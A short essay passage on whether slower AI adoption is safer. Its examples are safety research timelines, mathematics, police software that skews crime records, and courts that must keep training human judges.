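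Extra years help if someone uses them for work that would not otherwise be finished. If a safety problem takes eight years to solve, a transition that lasts ten years instead of five would help greatly. If the problem takes thirty years, the extra five would help much less, unless partial solutions are useful or people can agree to stop and wait. Extra years can even be harmful if rival armies use them to remove human checks.

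Slow adoption is safer as long as an institution can fix faults faster than it hands over more work. It also helps if the institution decides beforehand what would make it stop, since no single step is likely to look dangerous. Gradual adoption suits mathematics because a computer can check a proof and people can study it afterwards. But a police force whose software influences its crime records could use a faulty system for decades, because those records would seem to show that the system works.

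A court that automates its work over thirty years is safer than one that does it in three, provided it trains new judges throughout. If the slower court stops training judges in the first year, it may end up with nobody who has ever decided a case, while the faster court could still ask its judges to come back from retirement.
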